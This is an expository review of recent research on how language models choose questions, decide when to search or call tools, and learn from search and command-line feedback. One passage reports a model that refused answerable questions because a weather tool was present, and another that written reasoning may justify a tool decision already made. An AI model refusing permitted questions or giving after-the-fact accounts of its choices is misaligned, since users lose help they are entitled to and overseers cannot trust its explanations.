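If human thinking does work this way, it would be fairer to compare a brain with the model and harness together than with the model alone. But the match is with people's final judgments, so it is only indirect evidence about how they chose their experiments. A person also differs from the combined system in that no outside programmer wrote the part that does the comparing.

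### Training the skill into the weights

Developers can also train a model to ask good questions without a program's help. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models to play twenty questions, rewarding informative questions and correct guesses (*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, 2026). They then tested the models on animals and plants, two categories absent from the training data. The 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled its success rate, while the 14-billion-parameter model improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Both ran 25 to 36 times faster than the same models using the BED-LLM procedure, and they beat that procedure in two of the four comparisons.

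Some of the smaller model's improvement may have come from guessing sooner. Before training, it rarely named a specific animal or plant, so Hartmann and colleagues first encouraged guesses by rewarding it only for the outcome. They did not separate the effects of the two rewards. The skill transferred only slightly to a test in which the model questions a simulated patient before answering a medical question. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7 to 47.6 percent, and the larger one's barely changed.

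In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) had a language model imitate an ideal questioner instead. The teacher was a small program with no neural network. It tracked the probability of each possible answer and always asked the question with the highest expected information gain. The student, Llama-3.1-8B, learned from records of the teacher working on three kinds of puzzle.

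In one puzzle, the player has 18 queries to work out three hidden logic circuits. The student's success rate rose from 0 to 93 percent. In another, the player guesses a secret word from a list of 40 and learns which letters match. The student's average fell from 32 guesses to 3.4, compared with 2.3 for the teacher. In the third, the player compares films for a simulated user and then recommends a new one. On a scale where 0 is the user's favorite and 1 is the least favorite, the student's recommendation improved from 0.50 to 0.10.

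These results depended partly on what the student wrote down. The best version noted its current beliefs before each action, as the teacher had in the records. A student that learned only the teacher's actions did just as well on the circuits, but found the best film 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 34.5 percent for the best version. Giving this student the teacher's questions barely helped, but calculating the best recommendation from its own questions and their answers helped a lot. Like Llama-4-Scout in Battleship, it had obtained useful information but couldn't use it well.

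The student learned to ask good questions from records alone, as Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned to experiment by watching an expert. Ortega and colleagues' argument explains why these records were safe to imitate. The teacher had no access to the secret word either, so its choice of query revealed nothing about the word beyond what the earlier answers had revealed.

The student did not learn a general skill, however. When Li and colleagues trained it on two of the puzzles and tested it on the third, it did no better than the untrained model, whichever puzzle they left out. Two kinds of puzzle may have been too few for the student to learn what they had in common. Lampinen and colleagues' agents did generalize, but only to new causal structures of the same kind, a much smaller step than from circuits to films.

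### Tests that can only confirm

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other triples and learn whether each one fit. If you suspect that the rule is "even numbers increasing by two" and try 8, 10, 12, the answer will be yes. But that triple also fits Wason's actual rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order. You can learn that your rule is too narrow only by trying a triple that breaks it, such as 3, 7, 20.

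*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of the 29 people named the right rule on their first attempt, and 21 named it eventually. Those who were right the first time tried 1.79 triples that contradicted their current hypothesis for every one that fit it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Jhaveri and colleagues then gave language models the same kind of task with a variety of rules. They tested eleven setups, counting some models twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The ratio of contradicting to fitting triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so in every setup the models tested their hypotheses less critically than the people who succeeded immediately. Success rates ranged from 6 percent for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Wason's experiment, 72 percent of people eventually succeeded, but the figures are not directly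 comparable because Wason used a single rule, and the models had up to 45 turns and named a rule on each one.

The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that whether seeking confirmation is a mistake depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. If you suspect the rule is "increasing numbers" and it is really "increasing by two", then 1, 5, 9 fits your hypothesis but gets a no, which proves you wrong. A player who doesn't know whether a hypothesis is too broad or too narrow should test both sequences that fit it and sequences that don't.

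The games in *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) are designed to encourage hypotheses that are too narrow. The model is given three examples, such as a bat, a seabird and a small primate, and has to identify the rule as "animals" and not, say, "vertebrates". GPT-5.2-Chat did best of the 12 models tested, succeeding in 75 percent of games. Only 27 percent of its tests were ones it predicted would fit its hypothesis. That share was 66 to 82 percent for models without extended reasoning, the best of which succeeded in 41 percent of games.

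Better models might test more critically and also succeed more often for unrelated reasons. Bertolazzi and colleagues partly addressed this by analyzing individual games while allowing for differences between models, and games with more confirming tests still had worse results. Jhaveri and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they changed how models tested. They told the model either to build a triple that was the opposite of the last one in some respect, or to look for two rules, one for triples that fit and one for those that did not. Across these two versions, models that reasoned before answering succeeded 56 percent of the time on average, up from 42 percent. The other models benefited much less, and looking for two rules often made them do worse.

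A model that runs more confirming tests doesn't always do worse. When Jhaveri and colleagues turned on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3-32B, its success rate rose from 33 to 41 percent even though its ratio of contradicting to fitting triples fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A model can presumably make up for weak tests by reasoning more about the results.

They also trained models to look for counterexamples without being told to. This simple habit carried over to the blicket test, in which the player must find out which objects switch on a machine, and to correcting mistakes in mathematics. The full procedure that Li and colleagues taught their student, by contrast, did not transfer to new tasks.

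### Facts that change a decision

An answer can be informative but useless because it wouldn't change what you do. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models ask for facts that matter to a decision. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The model receives a request and incomplete records, and can question an operator who knows what the records leave out.

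In one task, the model plans rides for two vehicles. The operator knows that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. The two facts sound equally important, but only the first changes the best plan. Tang and colleagues call the second fact a twin. A model that asks about everything will learn both kinds of fact equally often, but one that thinks about its plan should favor the facts that change it.

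To calculate how much a hidden fact matters, they use the formula

$$\Delta=\min_x\,\max\{\ell_0(x),\,\ell_1(x)\}.$$

Here $\ell_0(x)$ is the loss from plan $x$ if the fact does not hold, and $\ell_1(x)$ is the loss if it does. The loss is 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out, and otherwise the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to 1. $\Delta$ is the loss from the safest plan the model could make without asking. It is 0 if the same plan is best whether or not the fact holds. Howard's rule for the value of information uses averages, but $\Delta$ uses the worse of the two cases, so it needs no estimate of how likely the fact is.

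The four models tested were much more recent than those in the Battleship study: GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google, and the Chinese models GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Between 5 and 28 percent of their first plans were impossible to carry out when they knew all the facts from the start, compared with 58 to 98 percent when they had to ask for them. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, but its average loss still rose from 0.03 to 0.60.

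GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. Before making their first plan, the other three models learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the twins. This small preference for the facts that mattered disappeared on most of the larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions in each of those tasks but learned only 37 percent of the facts that mattered.

These questions are harder to choose than questions in Battleship. A model playing Battleship learns from the prompt what is hidden, whereas a planner has to imagine which of many records could be wrong or out of date. The value of a fact can also depend on other hidden facts. In the task with two vehicles, the value of learning when vehicle 1 had to return could be 0.353 for a model that knew only the records, but 0.007 for one that knew everything else. Learning about a 25-minute limit on rides had a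 value of 0 on its own, but 0.141 once the model knew the other facts.

The operator also answered only questions about specific objects, so the model could not ask whether there was anything else it should know, a question real colleagues would usually answer. The 19 human participants played the operator, so the study does not show whether people would ask better questions than the models.

These people's replies revealed a problem with using a language model as the operator. After a wrong plan, they left out the fact needed to correct it in 43 percent of replies, often saying only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated operator left it out in 7 percent. Tang and colleagues adjusted their simulated operator to behave more like the people before testing the four models.

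### What the games leave out

Most of these games allow only yes/no questions, which makes the calculation easier but hides one of the most important choices, whether to ask a yes/no or an open-ended question. *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) let models identify a hidden object by asking almost any question, such as what it was made of. Llama-3.3-70B asked yes/no questions 94 percent of the time and succeeded in 39.4 percent of games. When the researchers required open-ended questions, it succeeded in 97.4 percent.

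Hutson and colleagues had no list of possible objects, so they could only estimate how informative a question was. They used a second language model to list properties that each answer suggested, such as "metal", and measured how far the resulting beliefs shifted. The size of the shift predicted how quickly the games ended, but a misleading answer would also shift beliefs.

The same difficulty is worse in open web search, because nobody can list everything a search might find. In the question about the perfume Curious, the name Britney Spears first appeared in a search result. A calculation over a fixed list of possibilities assigns no value to a query for adding a new one. BED-LLM can add candidates as it runs, but only those the model generates.

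A Spotter also answers the question the Captain asked, whereas a search engine responds to the wording of a query. A model that knows exactly what it needs to find out may therefore still get nothing useful from a search. An empty result does not mean that the answer is no, as the archive example showed.

Sources on the web also vary in reliability, and they copy from one another. In Battleship, the program assumed that every answer had the same one-in-ten chance of being wrong. Grand and colleagues suggest estimating that chance separately for each Spotter. This would not be enough on the web, because two pages that repeat the same mistaken report are not independent evidence. A query that finds the second page may add almost nothing.

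Finally, the prompts in these games make clear that something is hidden and that asking will help. A user's question to a search assistant often contains no such hint, so a model that asks excellent questions in Battleship might still answer the user from memory without searching.

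## Experiments on when a model decides to look something up

Before a model chooses a search query, it has to decide whether to search at all. It can answer some questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", from its weights even when a search engine is available. If a gap in the model's knowledge triggers its searches, they meet the guidance condition. But a model might also search just because its context describes a search tool.

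### What a tool's presence does on its own

A simple way to test whether models call tools because they lack knowledge is to give them a tool that can't answer the question. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 questions in ten subjects and paired each subject with a tool that could not answer its questions. For example, models had a translation tool when asked which language people speak in France. The six models tested called the tool in 2.4 to 76 percent of trials, depending on the model. They answered 98.2 percent of the questions correctly without tools, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of those calls.

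Having the tool available also made models less accurate when they didn't call it. Overall accuracy fell to 63.5 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4 to 23.4 percent, though it called the tool in only 7.8 percent of trials. It could identify an anemometer without tools, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. It apparently treated the tool as a limit on what it was allowed to answer. Other models were barely affected, and Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly.

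In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) worked out which part of the prompt makes a model call a tool. They gave Qwen3-8B programming tasks and measured the probability that its first token would open a tool call. The full prompt contained role instructions, a description of the tool and a template showing how to write a call. With this prompt and a neutrally worded request, the probability was 85 percent. It fell to practically zero when they removed the template, and was nearly 100 percent when they kept only the template, with no description of any tool. Empty messages and unrelated questions produced no calls, so the model was also responding to the task.

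The wording of the request could override this tendency. When the request was to discuss a piece of code instead of writing it, the probability of a tool call fell to 0.4 percent. This is sensible, since a discussion doesn't need a tool. But the model knew just as much about the code in both cases, so a gap in its knowledge does not explain the drop.

Gong and colleagues then averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of request. Adding this difference made the model call the tool on every "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it stopped the calls on "write" prompts. In all seven models they tested, the rest of the prompt had already created a tendency to call the tool, and words like "discuss" worked mostly by suppressing it.

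### How to measure need

A model's need for a tool could still affect its choice as well. To test this, researchers have to establish need separately for each model, since a problem that is easy for one may be impossible for another. They usually take the tools away and see whether the model fails.

In a University of Maryland study, *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had each model answer every question ten times without tools. They counted a tool as needed if the model gave even one wrong answer. This standard is strict, because a question the model gets right nine times out of ten still counts as needing a tool. It also gets stricter with more runs. An average of 22.5 percent of the factual questions needed a tool with five runs, and 31.4 percent did with fifteen.

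A model that fails without a tool may also fail with it, so Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, distinguish a model's need for a tool from the tool's utility, which is the change in the model's score when it uses the tool. They had GPT-OSS-120B describe 500 people, places and other things that users had mentioned in real chats, once without searching and once after a required search. Searching improved 44 percent of the 350 descriptions that had been weak or middling, but it made 32 percent of the 150 good ones worse. Utility is harder to predict than need because it depends on what the search engine returns as well as on the model and the question.

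### Needless calls and missing calls

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark that tests whether models call tools only when they need them. It has 18 environments, each with simulated tools and tasks at three levels of difficulty. Some require calculation, some factual knowledge, and some following a procedure, such as tracing a computer program. An easy task might be to add 20 and 20 or name the capital of France. A hard one might be to multiply two twelve-digit numbers or give the year of a treaty that the researchers invented. Without tools, six open models averaged 69 percent on the easy tasks and 16 percent on the hard ones.

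When given tools but no instructions about when to use them, the models made between about 2,100 and 4,400 calls on 2,250 tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks, an average of almost two per task. Some were justified, since the model failed about a quarter of the easy tasks without tools, and looking up a fact takes two calls in one environment. But these reasons would account for far fewer calls than the model made.

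Sun and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the prompt. Telling the models to use tools only if necessary had little effect. Telling them that tools were expensive reduced calls, including many that the models needed. For each call avoided, Qwen3-4B lost about two and a half times as much accuracy on hard tasks as on easy ones.

When the models had to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, the larger Qwen models improved somewhat, but the Llama models did worse. They wrote that they would call a tool and then never produced a valid call. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1 to 47.9 percent.

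Cheng and colleagues found that models both call tools they don't need and skip tools they do need. They gave four models, with three to eight billion weights each, 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions with a search tool. The models made one of these two errors on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B used the calculator needlessly on 38.2 percent of the problems and skipped it when needed on only 3.5 percent. Llama-3.2-3B used it needlessly on 15.0 percent and skipped it when needed on 39.0 percent. A general tendency to call tools doesn't explain Qwen3-8B's needless calls, because on the factual questions it skipped more needed calls than it made needless ones.

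Cheng and colleagues published counts that let us compare how often a model calls a tool when it needs one and when it doesn't. This comparison helps show how much need influences the model's choice, which the figures above don't show directly.

| Model | Arithmetic, tool needed | Arithmetic, not needed | Factual, tool needed | Factual, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
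| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

A model that called the tool exactly when it needed to would have a call rate of 100 percent when it needed the tool and zero when it didn't. These models were mostly much closer to calling it equally often in both cases. Need made a call more likely in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B, which used the calculator more often on problems it could already solve. Only Qwen3-8B on arithmetic made most of the calls it needed.

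### Reading need from inside the model

Perhaps these models simply contain no information about what they can't do. Researchers can check this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text. The probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

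$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, and $w$ and $b$ are values that the researchers fit to examples without changing the language model. Sun and colleagues used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and fitted the probe to 900 tasks, each labelled by whether the model had failed it without tools.

On new tasks, the probe's predictions of whether a model needed a tool had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the model. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needed a tool than to a randomly chosen task that didn't. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

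Sun and colleagues then used the probe to steer the models. If the probe estimated the probability that the model needed a tool at below 0.5, the harness started the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it started the reply with a sentence saying that the model needed one. Averaged over the six models, this cut tool calls by 38 percent and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 9.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B but rose by 5.2 for Llama-3.3-70B. Steering worked better than instructions did, as Qwen3-14B's results illustrate.

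| Set-up for Qwen3-14B | Tool calls on 2,250 tasks | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about when to call | 2,211 | 93.7% |
| Told to call only if necessary | 2,175 | 93.5% |
| Told that calls are expensive | 1,020 | 77.3% |
| Told that calls are expensive, and to reason first | 1,034 | 85.5% |
| Probe steers the reply | 1,227 | 92.4% |

Asking a model whether it needs a tool works less well than reading its hidden state with a probe. Sun and colleagues also steered Qwen3-4B by its own yes-or-no answer on whether it could do a task without tools. It answered 87.1 percent of tasks correctly this way and 90.4 percent with the probe, using about the same number of calls. Cheng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered that it didn't need a search for any of the 817 factual questions, although it had failed 28 percent of them at least once.

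The probe shows that a model's need for a tool can be predicted from its hidden state. This is weaker than Sun and colleagues' conclusion that models already know when they need tools, because the model may not use this information or represent it as a fact about its own abilities. The hidden state also records what is in the prompt, such as how long the numbers are, and long numbers alone are a good sign that a model will need a calculator. To test whether the probe relied on such cues, Sun and colleagues fitted another one only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. With a similar number of calls, Qwen3-4B answered 82.2 percent of tasks correctly using this probe and 84.8 percent using the original. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out surface cues.

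### From need to action

To look for a link between need and action inside the models, Cheng and colleagues fitted one probe to predict need and another to predict whether the model would call a tool. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. If the model's decision were a direct readout of its need, the two directions should line up, giving a cosine similarity near 1. A value of 0 means they are at right angles.

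In the middle layers of the Qwen models, the directions partly lined up on arithmetic, but they were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its first output token. They were also nearly at right angles in the final layer of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, with similarities of -0.02 for arithmetic and 0.03 for factual questions.

They also traced individual mistakes in two of the models. In most of these mistakes, the need probe was right but the model acted differently, often even when the probe's confidence was very high. When they used this probe to force or block Qwen3-8B's tool calls, the share of mismatches fell from 41.6 to 9.4 percent on arithmetic and from 30.5 to 19.9 percent on factual questions.

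Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing, but the comparison favors the probe, which they had trained on the correct answers about need, while nobody had trained the models on those answers. Need could still influence the decision in earlier layers or through other features, even with its direction at right angles to the calling direction. Pushing the hidden state along the calling direction corrected between 66 and 100 percent of the wrong decisions, so that direction does affect behavior. Cheng and colleagues didn't test the need direction this way, and they describe their evidence about it as correlational.

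The two studies seem to disagree about factual questions. Sun and colleagues report a strong signal across their benchmark, When2Tool, while Cheng and colleagues found a noticeably weaker signal for facts than for arithmetic. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. The hard factual tasks in When2Tool are about invented things, such as the "Accord of Velmorath", so a probe may only have to detect an unfamiliar name. Cheng and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of real questions designed to catch models repeating common falsehoods. The questions a model will get wrong in that set may look just like the ones it will get right.

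Sun and colleagues' own results support this explanation. Their probes for Qwen3-4B reached AUROCs of only 0.64 to 0.84 when fitted to six sets of real factual questions. The need to look something up is therefore hardest to detect for the kind of question that people often put to a search engine.

Overall, these models meet the guidance condition weakly. They contain some information about what they need, but it only loosely affects their choices, and the wording of the prompt can matter far more. Similarly, in twenty questions, GPT-4o could supply everything needed to compare questions but often failed to pick the best one. In both cases an outside procedure can make up for this, but then part of the selection happens outside the language model. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a program ask the user a question only when Howard's rule favored asking. This method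 matched or beat hand-tuned confidence cutoffs in 18 of 20 conditions.

### When calls cost nothing

A defender of these models could say that calling a tool too often is sensible if calls carry no penalty. By Howard's rule, such a call is worth making even if it raises the chance of a correct answer by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* that training that rewards only correct answers puts no penalty on calls.

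This is a good reply to anyone who counts every avoidable call as a mistake, since even a model that gets 98 percent of its sums right should use a free, reliable calculator every time. But the reply doesn't cover the calls that models fail to make. Llama-3.2-3B skipped a free calculator on three quarters of the arithmetic problems for which it needed one. The reply also doesn't explain what happened when Sun and colleagues told models that calls were expensive. A model guided by its needs would have given up the least useful calls first, but these models also gave up many useful ones.

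Access to a tool can lower a model's accuracy even when calls are free. Zeng and colleagues gave models grade-school math problems and a code-running tool. On problems that each model solved at least half the time without the tool, access to it lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 99.3 to 95.0 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 98.0 to 86.5 percent. GPT-5.2 made only one call for every ten of these problems, so some of its loss may have come from having the tool rather than from using it, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

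Searching before every answer can be sensible when searching has no penalty, but it isn't evidence of guidance, because the model does the same thing whether or not it knows the answer.

### Evidence from stronger models

The experiments on hidden states used open models with at most 70 billion weights, because researchers can't inspect the internals of closed ones. The evidence on the strongest models comes from their behavior and is mixed. In Zeng and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.20 calls per problem on problems it usually failed and 0.10 on those it usually solved. Gemini 3 Pro made almost the same number of calls on both, 0.88 and 0.86. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, made fewer calls on the problems it usually failed, 0.33 compared with 0.44.

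Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on describing people, places and things. It scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it could choose. Given the choice, it searched for 32 percent of the items, and searching for a random 32 percent would have scored about the same. Picking the better answer for each item in hindsight, with or without searching, would have scored 0.94, with searches for 39 percent. GPT-5.5 therefore searched about as often as it should have, but apparently often for the wrong items. The true gap between its choices and the best ones is smaller than 0.09, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some of the answers picked in hindsight were better only by chance.

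Better reasoning alone doesn't seem to prevent needless searching. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that needless searching was more pronounced in complex reasoning models and deep research systems, and that it built up over the turns of a conversation. Searching generally helped with questions that had an answer but made models worse at declining to answer those that had none.

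A closed model's written reasoning may not reveal why it searched, because the model can decide before it writes the reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), probes detected a model's decision to call a tool before its visible reasoning began. A sentence such as "I should check this" may therefore justify a choice the model has already made.

A more direct test would keep the question the same and change which facts a model has learned. Researchers could train a fact into its weights and check whether the model stops searching for that fact while still looking up similar ones it hasn't learned.

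## Training studies in which the model learns from inputs it chose

Many developers now continue to train language models after pretraining, while the models search or run code. Observations that a model chose can then change its weights, which is what the more demanding form of the learning condition requires. Much of the argument about language models and brains depends on the assumption that a model's weights were never trained through a loop of action and observation, which is true of ordinary pretraining but not of this later training. How closely the later training resembles an animal's learning depends on what it rewards and which tokens the model is trained to predict.

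### One round of reinforcement learning with search

The small model that answered the *Curious* question learned to search this way. Jin and colleagues began each round of training with a question from one of two public collections. The model reasoned and searched until it answered or ran out of searches. A program then gave a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for the queries.

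Reinforcement learning uses the reward to make whatever the model wrote in successful attempts more likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), one of two algorithms that Jin and colleagues tested, the model attempts the same question several times. Each attempt $i$ has a reward $r_i$ and receives an "advantage", which *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* gives as

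$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts are right, those two each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each have −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the two right attempts and lowers the probability of those in the other six, with limits on how far one update can go. If all eight attempts fail, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them.

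GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in an attempt. Training on an attempt like the *Curious* transcript would therefore reinforce the needless third search as strongly as the useful second one.

Even so, training with a search engine raised the off-the-shelf model's average score to 38.5 percent, from at most 23.9 percent when it was only prompted to search repeatedly. A version that started from the pretrained model, without other post-training, reached 43.1 percent. The same kind of training without a search engine reached only 27.6 percent, but that model also had no encyclopedia during the test. The comparison with prompted searching is fairer because both models could search the same encyclopedia.

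### Choosing observations without predicting them

Jin and colleagues excluded the search engine's tokens from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, still treats this as a firm rule. The rule exists because the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of tokens according to whether the attempt succeeded. If the loss included the passage about the perfume, a right answer would make the model more likely to write that passage itself and a wrong answer would make it less likely, although the model had written none of it.

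*Selective Rollout* (2026) also reports that including such text destabilizes training when the environment returns something unexpected. When Jin and colleagues included it, their model's average score fell from 43.1 to 34.3 percent.

Jin and colleagues tested only the reward-based loss, so this result does not show that learning to predict search results is harmful. A prediction loss, like the one in pretraining, always makes the text the search returned more likely. The reward-based loss makes that text less likely after a failure, so it does not teach the model to predict what searches return.

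According to active inference, a brain chooses its inputs and predicts them at the same time. A search model learns to do these in separate phases if the returned text is left out of the loss. It learns to predict text during pretraining, when it doesn't choose what it reads, and reinforcement learning with search then trains it only to choose. The mice running in virtual reality, by contrast, learned what their own movements would do to the scene. Estimating a query's expected information gain also requires some idea of what the query will return, which a search model has to get from pretraining or learn indirectly from which queries led to rewards.

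### Rewards for information gain

A reward for the final answer gives the same credit to useful and wasted searches in the same attempt. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a reward for each search. The model answered a question 12 times without any retrieved text and 12 times with the passage it had found. A second model grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein". The grouping gave a probability for each distinct answer before and after the search.

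The obvious reward would be the drop in entropy between the two sets of answers. But a model could earn that by becoming confident in a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues instead rewarded the rise in the probability of the right answer, $c^*$:

$$r=\log p(c^*\mid \text{question and passage})-\log p(c^*\mid \text{question}).$$

If a passage raises this probability from 20 to 80 percent, the reward is 2 bits. If the model already gave the right answer 98 percent of the time, the reward can't exceed 0.03 bits. The reward therefore favors searches for things the model doesn't know, while a reward for correct answers does so only indirectly.

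The total reward was 1 for a correct answer plus the average gain per search multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 0.6, a model with three billion parameters averaged 34.6 percent on the seven question sets that Jin and colleagues used, compared with 29.9 percent with a weight of 0. The other four weights gave between 30.4 and 32.7 percent, with no clear trend as the weight increased, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the best result suggests.

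These scores can be safely compared only within a single study. For example, Hu and colleagues measured an average of 32.0 percent for the seven-billion-parameter model that Jin and colleagues had trained from the pretrained version, while Jin and colleagues had reported 35.0 or 43.1 percent, depending on the algorithm.

This training adds an external reward for information gain, which pretraining lacks, much as Hartmann and colleagues did for twenty questions. The trainer must already know the answer, whereas a curious person usually doesn't. The formula also compares each passage with having no retrieved text, so a second search that returned the same passage could earn the same reward again, even though the model would already have the information in it.

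### Learning what an action will do

Several groups have trained models to predict the results of actions. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that records of experts show only what the experts did. A model that learns to book flights from successful bookings, for example, never sees what happens when someone enters an invalid date. The researchers took situations from such records, had the model propose other actions, carried them out and saved the results. The model first learned to predict these results and then to imitate the expert, without needing a reward at any step.

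They tried this with three models in eight environments, and it beat imitation alone in all 24 comparisons, by 0.9 to 18.4 percentage points. The largest gain came in a simulated online shop, where the smallest model's success rate rose from 41.8 to 60.2 percent. The average gain was smallest for answering questions with free-form searches, perhaps because search results are much harder to predict than the next page of a shop.

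Both models trained for the same number of steps, but the one that learned to predict results trained on a far wider range of actions, so some of its advantage may come from more varied data. In one control, Zhang and colleagues used the same alternative actions as examples of what not to do, without showing the results. This produced about half of the improvement in the shop and somewhat less than half in a household simulation. The control is imperfect because this training collapsed soon afterward.

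Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, trained two copies of a smaller model, Qwen3, on the same 50,000 records of the model DeepSeek-V3.2 working at a command line. One copy learned to predict only DeepSeek's reasoning and commands, while the other also learned to predict the terminal's output. Both copies then went through identical reinforcement learning, which involved no prediction.

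The copies performed about equally well before the reinforcement learning and differed afterward. On 89 hard command-line tasks, the model with four billion weights succeeded in 7.2 percent of attempts if it had learned to predict output and 5.6 percent if it had not. With eight billion weights, the copy that had learned to predict output succeeded in slightly fewer attempts (11.0 against 12.3 percent) but solved more of the tasks at least once in 16 attempts (27.0 against 23.6 percent). The copy that learned only commands also got worse at predicting terminal output during this training. Leaving observations out of the loss can thus weaken the ability to predict them that a model gained in pretraining.

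This is the best evidence that learning to predict results helps in itself. But DeepSeek had chosen all the commands, so Qwen3, like the yoked learners in the antenna study, learned from choices it didn't make. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether learning from one's own choices helps.

In Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, the commands were the model's own. They added a prediction loss to reinforcement learning at a command line:

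$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}.$$

The first term covers only the tokens the model wrote, and the second only what the terminal returned. This lets the model learn from failures, which made up more than 85 percent of attempts in some of the training. An error message shows what a command does even if the task fails.

On the same 89 tasks, the added loss raised the success rate of a model with 8 billion weights from 2.70 to 5.17 percent, and of one with 14 billion weights from 5.17 to 10.79 percent. It made almost no difference on these tasks for a model already trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations (7.87 against 7.64 percent), though that model improved on easier tests. When Zhang, Makhija and colleagues added this loss to their own runs after ordinary imitation, the smaller model improved only from 5.6 to 5.9 percent and the larger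 one fell from 12.3 to 9.6 percent. Learning to predict the results of its own commands may therefore help a model most when it has not learned from an expert.

Shrivastava and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.05. At 0.2, some models drifted toward commands whose output was easy to predict but useless. This looks like the dark-room problem in a real system. The cause must be less direct than in the theory, though, because the prediction loss doesn't reward a model for picking predictable commands.

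### Does the prediction have to be right?

A model could benefit from this kind of training without learning anything about its environment. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* They used a related method, in which the model writes out some reasoning and a prediction and earns a reward if the prediction resembles what happened. In one control, they scored predictions against real results from unrelated steps, and in another they gave rewards by coin flip. The models then did household tasks in a text game, with or without a list of the available actions.

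| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved, with list | Tasks solved, without list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Scored against true results | 57.0% | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| Scored against unrelated results | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 14.3% |

With the list, training on coin flips produced almost three quarters of the improvement that training on true results did. Without it, the model trained on true results did worst of the three trained models. All three attempted far fewer impossible actions than the untrained model and got stuck in far fewer loops. Practice at writing out reasoning in this game may have been enough to produce these two improvements.

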